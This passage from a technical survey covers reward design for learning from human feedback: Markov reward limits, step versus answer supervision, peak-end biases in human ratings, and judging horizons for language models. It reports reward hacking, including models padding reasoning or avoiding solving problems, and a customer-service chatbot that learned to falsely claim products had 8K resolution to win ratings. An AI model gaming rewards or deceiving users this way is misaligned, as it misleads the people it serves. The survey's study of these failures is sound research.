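$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

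The agent cannot influence $J(\mu)$, so maximising the sum of advantages also maximises the final score. This holds for any fixed $\mu$, even one that plays poorly. It is not guaranteed when the trainer compares the agent with its own current policy, as COACH assumes, because $\mu$ then keeps changing.

Adding up the chances themselves can give the wrong answer. The table shows two routes from a position with a 0.5 chance of success. On the steady route, the final result is a matter of luck, so the last figure is the average score.

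| Route | Chance after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding | 0.8, 0.6, 1 | 2.4 | +0.5 |
| Steady | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | +0.4 |

An agent that treats each chance as a reward takes the steady route and loses one time in ten. The chance after a step is the action value under $\mu$, and Jia and colleagues prove that an agent that adds up action values can lose at least a third of the highest possible score. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the general point that accumulated step rewards decide what the agent does, so scores that look sensible for each step can still lead it to choose the wrong action. The agent will miss the best outcome if the accumulated rewards rank a worse action above the best one, and it may miss it if the two actions tie.

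### When the order of actions matters

An agent at a closed door can knock, which leaves it at the door, or enter, which ends the episode. Let $k$ be the reward for knocking and $e$ the reward for entering. If the agent knocks $n$ times and then enters, its return is

$$K + \gamma^n (e - K), \qquad\text{where}\qquad K = \frac{k}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent should enter at once if $e$ is larger than $K$ and knock forever if $e$ is smaller. If they are equal, every number of knocks is equally good. No choice of rewards therefore makes a single knock better than every other plan. If a host gives +1 for the knock and +1 for coming in, $K$ is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which creates a positive circuit.

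The problem is that the state is described as "at the door" both before and after the knock. If the state also records whether the agent has knocked, the host can give +1 for entering after a knock, -1 for entering without one and 0 for knocking. Knocking once and then entering now earns 0.9, knocking twice and then entering earns 0.81, and walking straight in earns -1.

In other tasks, the agent's location seems to be all that a state needs, and a Markov reward still fails. Suppose an episode passes through two states, the agent can go left or right in each, and the person wants it to take the same action in both, whichever it is. Let $f$ be the reward in the first state and $g$ the reward in the second. Then

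$$\bigl[f(L)+g(L)\bigr] + \bigl[f(R)+g(R)\bigr] = \bigl[f(L)+g(R)\bigr] + \bigl[f(R)+g(L)\bigr].$$

The two matching routes together earn exactly as much as the two mixed ones, so they cannot both be better than both mixed ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this for any discount factor and any rule for moving between the two states. Suppose that "always left" and "always right" are both optimal. All optimal policies share the same action values, so left and right must both be optimal actions in each state. Going left in one state and right in the other is therefore optimal too. Their proof is written for the task of acting differently in the two states, which becomes this task if the action names are swapped in one state. They also mention "always move the same direction" on a grid as a task that no Markov reward captures.

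*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can make a certain set of policies optimal, and no others, only if the task amounts to a list of allowed actions for each state that the agent may combine freely. Giving 0 for allowed actions and -1 for the rest turns any such list into a reward. The right-or-wrong labels from the first section work the same way. The rule also excludes tasks that require random choices, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

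A designer who only wants acceptable behaviour could avoid the problem by rewarding "left" everywhere, but a program that learns from a person's verdicts cannot. If the person scores matching routes 1 and mixed routes 0, the least-squares step rewards predict 0.5 for all four routes. The program therefore cannot distinguish matching routes from mixed ones, however many routes the person scores.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 tasks had no Markov reward, and the share of these tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People do not choose tasks at random, so these results don't measure how often the problem arises in practice. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method for finding a suitable reward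 or determining that none exists, but the designer has to specify the task and the environment completely.

### Adding history to the state

The standard remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. In the two-state task, the second state splits into "arrived after left" and "arrived after right", and a reward of 1 for repeating the earlier action is then enough. In principle this always works, because if the state records everything the agent has done, rewards can reproduce any score for the whole sequence.

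Including the full history in the state creates a very large number of states. With four possible moves, there are about a million different histories of ten moves, and the agent will meet most of them once or never. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Recording one relevant fact, such as the knock, adds far fewer states, but somebody has to know which fact matters.

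Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train a neural network to find the relevant facts. In one of their tasks, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. The network carries a small memory from step to step and learns from one score for each trajectory. The simplest version predicts the final score after every step and uses the change in its prediction as the step's reward, as the chess judge does with the chance of winning. Its step rewards were often poor because it was trained only to get the final prediction right. A version that predicted each step's reward and added them up did better.

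The agent then received the learned rewards, with the network's memory as part of its state. It did as well as agents that had the true rewards and hidden facts, and sometimes better. A program produced the scores, and the researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough memory for each task. Early and colleagues suggest that the memory could also represent a person's biases when they look back on an episode.

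### When the interpretations agree

In some situations a designer doesn't have to decide what a signal means, because several interpretations lead to the same choice.

| Situation | What agrees | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is myopic ($\gamma = 0$) | Reward and action value are the same number, and the advantage ranks the actions in a state in the same order | Comparisons between actions in different states |
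| The task has only one step | The same, at any discount factor | The same |
| Two segments start in the same state, both end the episode, and nothing depends on chance | Partial return and regret give the same probability of preferring either segment | Predictions for any other pair |

At $\gamma = 0$, the advantage is the reward minus the policy's average reward in the current state. Changing the policy changes this average, but by the same amount for every action in that state. Right-or-wrong labels also fit this case if the person labels only the best action right, although they don't show how much better that action is.

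All these agreements assume that the person's judgement comes from a Markov reward. The walks left-left and left-right start in the same state and both end the episode, so partial return and regret rank them the same way. If the person wants the two actions in a walk to match, both rankings can be wrong.

### Learning from one score per episode

When the person scores only whole episodes, the program can drop the assumption that the score is a sum of step rewards. Efroni and colleagues keep it, and Chatterji and colleagues do not. In their model, a list of features $\phi(\tau)$ describes the whole trajectory $\tau$, and the probability that the person calls it good is

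$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}.$$

The weights $w$ are unknown, so after each episode the program estimates them from all the verdicts so far. It then adds a bonus for trajectories whose scores are still uncertain and chooses the policy with the highest expected score, including the bonus. The bonus makes the program keep trying a kind of behaviour until there is evidence that it is bad.

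The best policy may depend on the past even if the features are sums over steps. Suppose one action remains, and the agent can either leave its total $w\cdot\phi$ unchanged or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If the total is -2, leaving it unchanged gives a 12% chance of approval and gambling gives 26%. If the total is +2, leaving it unchanged gives 88% and gambling gives 74%. The agent should therefore gamble at -2 but not at +2, even though the current state and the available actions are the same in both cases.

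Chatterji and colleagues prove that the program's total shortfall against the best policy over $N$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, so the average shortfall per episode falls to about a tenth with a hundred times as many episodes. However, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the weights get larger, and finding the best policy in each round may take too much computation. They give a faster version for cases where the features are sums over steps and the agent can explore all of them, but its guarantee is weaker.

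Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the approach to graded scores from 0 to $K-1$. Each grade $i$ has its own weights $w_i$, and its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}}.$$

The agent maximises the expected grade. A grade carries more information than a yes or no, but the proven bound on the shortfall again grows as about $\sqrt{N}$, so the theory does not show that grades speed up learning.

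The experiments used an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent had to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger cell. It learned to do this over 6,000 episodes with four or six grades, and more slowly when some grades were random. Elahi and colleagues generated the grades by computer and assumed that the agent already knew how likely each move was to succeed. They also replaced the exploration bonus from the proof, which can be too large in practice. The agent chose actions from its current state alone, so the experiments did not test whether it could learn behaviour that depends on the past.

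Scoring whole episodes seems wasteful compared with scoring steps. Jia and colleagues show that the loss can be limited when a program learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Like Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, the program fits step rewards to the scores by least squares, and it then plans with them. The error is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $n$ the number of episodes. $C$ measures how rarely the recordings contain the state-action pairs that other policies would visit. Episodes that are twice as long may need eight times as many scores. This is a lot, but it is far better than the exponential growth that earlier analyses suggested.

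The result assumes that the true score is a sum of Markov rewards. Putting the whole history into the state satisfies that assumption but makes $C$ very large, because the recordings then have to contain almost the same trajectories as the new policy. Jia and colleagues point out that this applies to language models, whose state is the entire text so far.

### Marking answers or marking steps

Developers who train language models to solve problems can reward the final answer (outcome supervision) or each step of the written reasoning (process supervision). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain when a program can check answers, but uninformative about which step went wrong. Process rewards give more detail, but they are harder to collect and easier for the model to exploit.

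In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps in school maths problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on answers alone needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and feedback on steps greatly reduced the reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a large set of human judgements of whether individual steps were correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites their work among the evidence that models trained to score steps improve mathematical reasoning more than models trained to score results.

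Much of the early success came from choosing among finished answers. A model wrote many solutions, a second model scored every step, and the program kept the solution whose worst step had the highest score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed that reinforcement learning instead added up the step scores. They trained a scoring model on PRM800K and used it to train three language models. With the usual sum of future scores, training collapsed at the beginning. Steps that only planned or discussed the problem scored well, while attempts to solve it risked a low score, so the models learned to think about problems without solving them.

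Human raters judge whether each step is correct, but a correct step may bring the solution no nearer. If the step scores are added up, useless steps can therefore increase the reward. Three sound steps and one blunder might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and -0.5, a total of 2.2. Three more sound but useless steps would raise the total to 4.9. Similarly, Knox and Stone's frog could earn more approval by staying away from the water.

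Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, which stays at -0.5 however much the model pads its answer. Each step up to the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and later steps receive 0. Models trained this way reasoned about as well as models trained on checked answers, after 30% as many training steps. The best result, an average of 53.3% on five sets of maths problems, came from adding checked answers for a tenth of the training problems. Some models trained with the minimum still learned to give answers with one step or none. Long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker wrongly accepted could also ruin training within five updates.

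Another approach needs no human verdicts on steps. A program has the language model complete a half-finished solution many times and measures the share of completions that reach the right answer. Many developers use this share as the reward for the latest step. Jia and colleagues call this theoretically incorrect because the share is an action value. They recommend rewarding the change in the share instead, which gives a correct but useless step a reward of about 0.

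Palandye and colleagues compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers, using school maths problems and a small, half-billion-parameter model. A program checked each step against a reference solution. The step reward was the proportion of correct steps, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers warn that such a reward can still encourage a model to write unnecessary steps.

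| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding steps gave the most correct answers, but the reasoning did not improve with them. The paper's abstract reports more valid steps, but a closer analysis of 45 problems found that only 22% of solutions from the model rewarded for steps were logically sound, against 40% for the model rewarded for answers. The step-rewarded model also tended to write too much, and its solutions differed from the reference length by about 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the other model. The 90–10 mixture produced the best reasoning among the trained models (60%). These percentages are based on few problems. The dip at 10% is hard to explain. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted, but chance differences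 between training runs could also explain it.

Recent methods try to keep the detail of step scores without letting those scores override the result. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method compares step scores only among solutions with the same outcome, so a well-written wrong solution cannot rank above a right one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on final answers alone can also teach a model to check individual steps. The improvement was more stable in a model that was already good at checking steps.

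A correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easier to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely reached a right answer through faulty reasoning on a set of maths problems, since there are so many possible wrong answers. When models had to say which of two responses people preferred, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, and rewarding only the choice reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it.

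## Do people add up what they saw when they rate a whole episode?

Adding up step scores ruined the training of Cheng and colleagues' language models, and taking the worst score instead repaired it. A person who rates a whole episode also has to combine many impressions into one number. Most algorithms that learn from such ratings assume that people add, with every step counting equally:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

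Psychologists have tested whether people rate pain and films by adding up their experience of each moment, and found that they don't. The worst moment and the last one strongly affect the rating, while the length of the episode has very little effect. Hardly anyone has tested this on ratings of artificial agents.

### Sums and snapshots

Researchers weight steps equally mostly by default. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) divides the estimated quality of a trajectory equally among its steps because it is not known in advance which steps were responsible for it. Kharyal and colleagues assume a discounted sum, in which the last step of a 200-step clip counts 14% as much as the first at $\gamma = 0.99$.

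In any sum of this kind, an extra bad moment makes an episode worse and an extra good one makes it better, a property that seems hard to give up. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, proposed that people's ratings lack this property. In their model, people remember a few snapshots of an episode and take a weighted average of them. The weights add up to 1 however long the episode lasts, so an extra moment that is bad, but less bad than the others, can improve the rating. Length has little or no effect of its own, a result they call duration neglect. In the simplest version of the model, the peak-end rule, the rating is the average of the most intense moment and the last one.

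### Experiments on pain and films

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most of the men found those extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, though anyone who wanted to minimise total pain would have chosen the shorter. In a second experiment, where people didn't rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 also chose the longer one.

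The improvement at the end seems to explain why most participants chose the longer trial. Of the 21 men whose reported discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 14, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. Most participants could say which trial had lasted longer but made little use of that knowledge, so forgetting does not explain the result.

People who rate an agent are judging someone else's episode, and Kahneman and colleagues describe two results about such judgements. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak and the last value together explained 94% of the variation in their judgements, and duration explained only 3% more. Doctors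 and nurses who rated their patients' discomfort during a colonoscopy also based their ratings on the worst and final moments.

People might pay more attention to length if they know beforehand that they will give a rating, as raters of agents usually do. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 96 students plotless film clips in short and long versions, with the long ones lasting about three times as long. Half the students knew from the start that they would rank the clips, and the others ranked them from memory without warning. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Advance notice may therefore make people consider length more, but length still mattered little.

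A later trial supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports the exact peak-end rule. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) studied 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients had less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9, p = 0.006). But their procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, which could be due to chance, so the trial mainly tested the effect of a milder ending, not of additional pain.

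Patients' ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone, and barely correlated with duration (0.10). Duration and average pain varied by similar proportions between patients and were unrelated to each other, so if patients had added up their pain, their ratings would have correlated about equally with both. These patients seem to have averaged their pain, though perhaps over more than the peak and final moments.

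*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an episode's duration, beginning or trend. Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions. They thought duration would matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect, and that the beginning sometimes dominates. In other cases only the end may count, as when hope turns into disappointment.

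### What a program would learn from such ratings

Suppose a household robot bumps into a chair, spills a drink and drops a tray, and a rater considers these steps worth -2, -5 and -8. In another episode the robot does the same and then scrapes a wall, which the rater considers worth -4. The last column of the table shows the reward a program would infer for the scrape from these two episodes if it assumed that ratings are sums.

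| How the rater combines the steps | Three mishaps | With one scrape | With ten scrapes | Inferred reward for a scrape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | -15 | -19 | -55 | -4 |
| Average of all steps | -5 | -4.75 | -4.2 | +0.25 |
| Average of worst and last | -8 | -6 | -6 | +2 |

The scrape lowers the sum but raises both averages. For the peak-end rater, the program predicts that ten scrapes would raise the rating to 12, but the rater would still give -6. An agent that maximised the inferred reward would scrape the wall as often as it could.

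Duration neglect can distort the learned reward even without mishaps. In the corridor, where every step has a reward of -1, the direct walk takes three steps, while another walk takes four steps towards the goal and one away. Both have the same worst moment and the same ending, so a peak-end rater gives each -1. If all steps in the same direction earn the same reward, the program can fit these ratings only with -1/3 for a step towards the goal and +1/3 for a step away. In a long enough corridor, an undiscounted agent would then walk away from the goal forever. A real rater would probably mark down the wrong turn itself, but the rating would still leave out the lost time.

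### Marks and ratings of artificial agents

The patients and film viewers rated how an experience felt, whereas people who rate an agent judge how well it did a task. They have a good reason to give the ending extra weight, because it often shows whether the task succeeded. In Knox and colleagues' delivery experiment, people gave the value of the van's final state almost as much weight as the rewards along the way. If ratings of agents depend heavily on the ending, the reason could be concern with the outcome as well as a quirk of memory.

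Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about moments instead of whole episodes. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had people give an agent instructions in a simulated house, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters watched recordings of these five-minute episodes and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went backwards. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The team preferred marks to comparisons between whole episodes because free-form episodes differ in their rooms, conversations and tasks, which makes them hard to compare.

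The reward model is a neural network with a memory that assigns a utility $U_t$ to everything that has happened up to time $t$, rather than adding up the marks. The program treats a mark of progress between two moments as a preference for the later one, and a mark of regress as a preference for the earlier one. It fits the utilities with the usual preference formula, using them in place of partial returns, and leaves out pairs of moments with both progress and regress marked between them.

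The reward for a step is the change in utility, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$, as with the chess judge in the previous section. An agent that picks up an object and drops it again therefore earns no net reward if the utility returns to its earlier level. But it may not return to that level, because the utility depends on the whole history.

Agents trained with both this reward and imitation of people succeeded about twice as often as purely imitative agents at placing one object next to another. In live sessions with people, they reached about 92% of the human success rate. Marks of progress can evidently train a capable agent, but researchers would also need an overall score for each episode from the same raters to learn how people turn many moments into one verdict.

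Kharyal and colleagues collected overall ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged hopping robot. The raters could choose their own scales, and used between 4 and 12 classes. They frequently gave different ratings to clips that had similar returns under the task's built-in reward function. They may not have been adding up rewards, but the same pattern would appear if they added up rewards different from the built-in ones, rated carelessly, or changed their standards over time.

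The instructions make the ratings even harder to interpret. Participants read that an arm that stayed near the target throughout was better than one that reached it several times, which was better than one that reached it once and left. Their ratings may not show how they would have judged the clips without this guidance. The clips are also unsuitable for detecting duration neglect. Every arm clip had 50 steps. Hopper clips ran for up to 200 steps but ended early if the hopper fell, so longer clips usually showed better hopping.

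Treating the ratings as discounted sums did little harm, whether or not the raters were adding up what they saw. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings calculated from the built-in returns. In clips of equal length that show one repeated movement, the sum, the average and the worst moment may often rank behaviour similarly. The researchers have published the clips and ratings, so others can check whether the worst or last moments predict the ratings better than the return does.

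### Learning how the judge combines moments

A program can also try to learn the judge's method from the ratings. The network of Early and colleagues, which learned to keep track of whether an agent had collected a key, could in principle keep track of a rater's impressions as well. Their model is still a sum, but each reward also depends on a hidden state $h$:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

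The function $\delta$ updates the hidden state after each step. For the peak-end rater, $h$ only needs to contain the worst moment so far, the current rating and the rating before the latest step. The reward for each step is the current rating minus the previous one. The robot's four steps earn -2, -3, -3 and +2, for a total of -6. A second scrape would earn 0, because it changes neither the worst moment nor the ending. An agent that can see $h$ would therefore scrape the wall once but have no reason to scrape it again.

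In the key task, the mean squared error of the predicted scores was 7.8 for a plain sum and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the three networks with memory. On all but one measure, the best network still beat a plain sum trained on correct scores until the experimenters swapped at least 30% of the network's own training scores. But none of the scores came from people, so it is unknown whether the method can recover a human rater's habits from a realistic number of ratings.

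If it can, the designer must decide how to handle those habits. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and could then put more of the budget into a few important moments. They leave open whether an agent should maximise such ratings or correct for the bias. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the longer cold-water trial as a mistake, which favours correcting for the bias. The designer cannot decide from the ratings alone, because a hidden state that records a fact about the world, such as the key, has the same mathematical form as one that records a bias.

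### When people come closer to adding

Choices about future money fit a sum better. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, asked 25 people to choose between money now and later payments, including series of three payments of $1,000 spaced one or five years apart. All the payments were hypothetical. From 14 choices per schedule, the researchers estimated how much immediate money each person considered equally good. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds up the results,

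$$V = \sum_n \frac{R}{1+kT_n},$$

fitted significantly better than one in which payments raise each other's value (p < 0.001). Here $R$ is the size of a payment, $T_n$ is the delay before payment $n$, and $k$ measures impatience. The data were noisy, with an average error of $272 across the models.

These weights fall hyperbolically with delay, whereas reinforcement learning uses powers of $\gamma$. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means their preferences can reverse. With $k = 1$, a reward of 10 now is better than 15 one step later, which is worth 7.5. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.91 and 1.25, so the larger one is better. A constant $\gamma$ prevents this reversal because the extra delay shrinks both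 values by the same factor. The evidence from Zarr and colleagues is less clear, since the exponential model fitted 7 of their 25 participants best, more than any other model.

Choosing between payments is also quite unlike rating behaviour. People see the amounts and dates on the screen, so they have nothing to remember, and they look ahead instead of back. Discounting gives the last payment the least weight, while the peak-end rule gives the last moment of an experience extra weight. The result shows that people can value a sequence roughly as a sum when they see all its parts at once.

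Showing two clips side by side might help for the same reason. If the clips are the same length, viewers don't have to account for duration. They can also replay the clips and compare them moment by moment. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that people who chose the longer trial would have taken their hand out of the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered them a dry towel. Seeing the extra half-minute as a separate choice would presumably have corrected the error. Comparison alone does not correct it. The men in the experiment did choose between two trials, but they had experienced them one after the other and had to rely on memory.

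Viewers have even less to forget when clips are very short, such as the one- to two-second clips in the earlier system that Zhang and colleagues describe. But very short clips also show less of what the agent's actions lead to, so viewers' answers depend more on what they imagine will happen next.

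## Over what horizon do people judge language models, and over what horizon should the models be trained?

People who compare replies from a language model usually see even less of what follows than people who watch short clips. They read two replies to the same prompt, choose one, and never learn what the user did with it. The developer then trains the model to write the kind of reply that raters choose. One horizon is how far ahead the rater looks when judging a reply, and the other is how many later judgements count towards the model's reward for that reply. Developers can set the two separately. Raters who see more of the consequences can better judge whether a reply helped, but rewarding the model for later judgements gives it an incentive to influence them.

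### One answer as one step

In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, an action is a complete reply, and the user's next message produces the next state. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the developers of ChatGPT and several other chatbots fitted a score to comparisons of single replies, then trained the model to maximise that score for each reply separately. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, even though the conversation may continue for many turns. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained.

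The model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm often treats these tokens as steps. But the user does not respond between tokens, so treating them as steps is only a way of finding a good reply and involves no planning of the conversation.

Whether the short horizon does harm depends on what the raters' scores include. Suppose a user asks a vague question. An immediate answer is worth 0.6, while a request for details is worth only 0.2 in itself but leads to an answer worth 0.9. If raters score each reply by itself, a myopic model answers immediately, although asking first is better for any γ above 0.44. If raters take the later answer into account, they might give the request 0.8, and the myopic model asks. A model with γ = 0.9 would then count the later answer twice. It would earn the most reward by never answering, since endless requests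 for details are worth 0.8/(1 - 0.9) = 8, compared with about 1.6 for one request followed by an answer.

Knox and colleagues therefore find the usual training easier to justify if raters judge by regret, because the raters have then already considered a reply's later effects, so the model doesn't have to. This defence requires that raters can predict those effects, which is harder when they depend on another person.

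A developer who wants the model to plan ahead cannot simply raise the discount factor γ, because comparisons of single replies yield the same fitted rewards whatever its value. The regret model would avoid this problem, but it is hard to fit for a language model.

### Judging after the outcome

One remedy is to let raters see what happened before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise customers, where the value of the advice depends on what the customer buys. A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to predict that value:

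$$\text{foresight} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$. The belief $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, so the chatbot can raise the first quantity by making the customer too optimistic. The belief $P$ comes from a separate model of the world that does not use what the chatbot said. Even if this model makes mistakes, the chatbot cannot make its errors more favourable by misdescribing a product.

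In the main experiment, a simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored -1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose one consultation from each pair, either immediately or after the customer had learned something about the purchase.

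Training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction while the true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on judgements made after the outcome raised both satisfaction and benefit.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

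| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot had served its customers much worse. This is direct evidence that people's immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in usefulness. However, the setting favoured deception, since participants could not check the chatbot's claims before buying, and they chose from preset questions with prepared replies. The study is also weaker evidence about training on human hindsight than the table might suggest, because people only evaluated the finished chatbots, and all the feedback used in training came from a language model.

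The method lengthens the judge's horizon without making the chatbot plan over many conversations. It is easiest to apply when the important consequence comes soon and is simple to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough for advice whose effects unfold in several stages, as those of career or medical advice presumably would.

### Judging whole conversations

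For tasks such as teaching, much of the outcome appears in the conversation itself, so a judge can wait until the conversation ends to rate it. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that judging single turns can mislead. A seller's very high asking price may look like a mistake but be a sensible way to open a negotiation.

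Their method compares two complete conversations that start from the same situation. It never assigns a reward to each turn. It defines the action value $Q(x,y)$ of reply $y$ at point $x$ as the probability that the finished conversation will beat another complete conversation by the current model. Apart from terms that keep the model close to its starting point, each round of training changes the policy by

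$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, Q(x,y)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If two replies are equally likely, lead to a win 70% and 40% of the time, and $\eta = 2$, the better one rises from 50% to 65%. Shani and colleagues prove that a version of the method for small problems converges to a policy that no other policy beats, once the score includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

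They tested the new method on a language model that had to teach a topic to a simulated student, who might prefer discussion to lectures. One baseline was trained on comparisons of single replies, in which the judge had to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. With a three-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the new method's conversations to this baseline's at least 93% of the time. The judge preferred a more conventional method, which fitted a reward to whole conversations, to the same baseline 82% of the time. With a smaller model, the figures were 72% for the new method and 55% for the conventional one.

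Another method used better information about single replies. The program continued the conversation from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the results. This method still lost to conventional training on whole conversations 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that these estimates of a reply's value become outdated as the model changes, since asking a question is more useful if the model has learned to use the answer.

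Language models did all the judging. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the comparisons with the first rival, and the smaller Flan-T5 XL judged the last comparison. The results show that a program can learn from verdicts on whole conversations, but not that people can give reliable verdicts. A person who rates a long conversation may give the ending too much weight, as participants did in Kahneman and colleagues' cold-water experiment. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several related methods, including versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) that learn from multi-turn conversations.

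### Unfinished reasoning

Some training data contains judgements of reasoning that has not yet reached an answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done. They propose to read preferences over such fragments as regret, in the form

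$$V^*(x) - Q^{\mu}(x,y).$$

The first term is the best value anyone could achieve from the text so far, $x$. The second is the expected value after the next step $y$ if the policy $\mu$ that wrote the text also finishes it. Knox and colleagues' regret instead assumes that the text is finished optimally after the step. Suppose the best achievable value is 1, and a correct step leads to a value of 0.9 if a careful model continues but 0.5 if a careless one does. The step's regret is then 0.1 for the careful model and 0.5 for the careless one, while Knox and colleagues' version would be 0 for both.

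Their method, RePO, trains the policy directly. Its score combines the quantity that DPO uses with a term for how much the writer's later steps differ from those of the best policy. On school maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 80.5% correctly after RePO and 77.3% after DPO. KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and does not use regret, reached 79.7%. With a larger model, KTO was slightly ahead of RePO on this test.

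Kim and colleagues also removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added training pairs that marked the complete versions as preferred. This extra data raised DPO's score from 72.6% to 77.7% but barely changed RePO's. They conclude that regret already accounts for people's tendency to mark down incomplete reasoning. But a judge who rewarded only the final answer would also prefer a solution that contains one.

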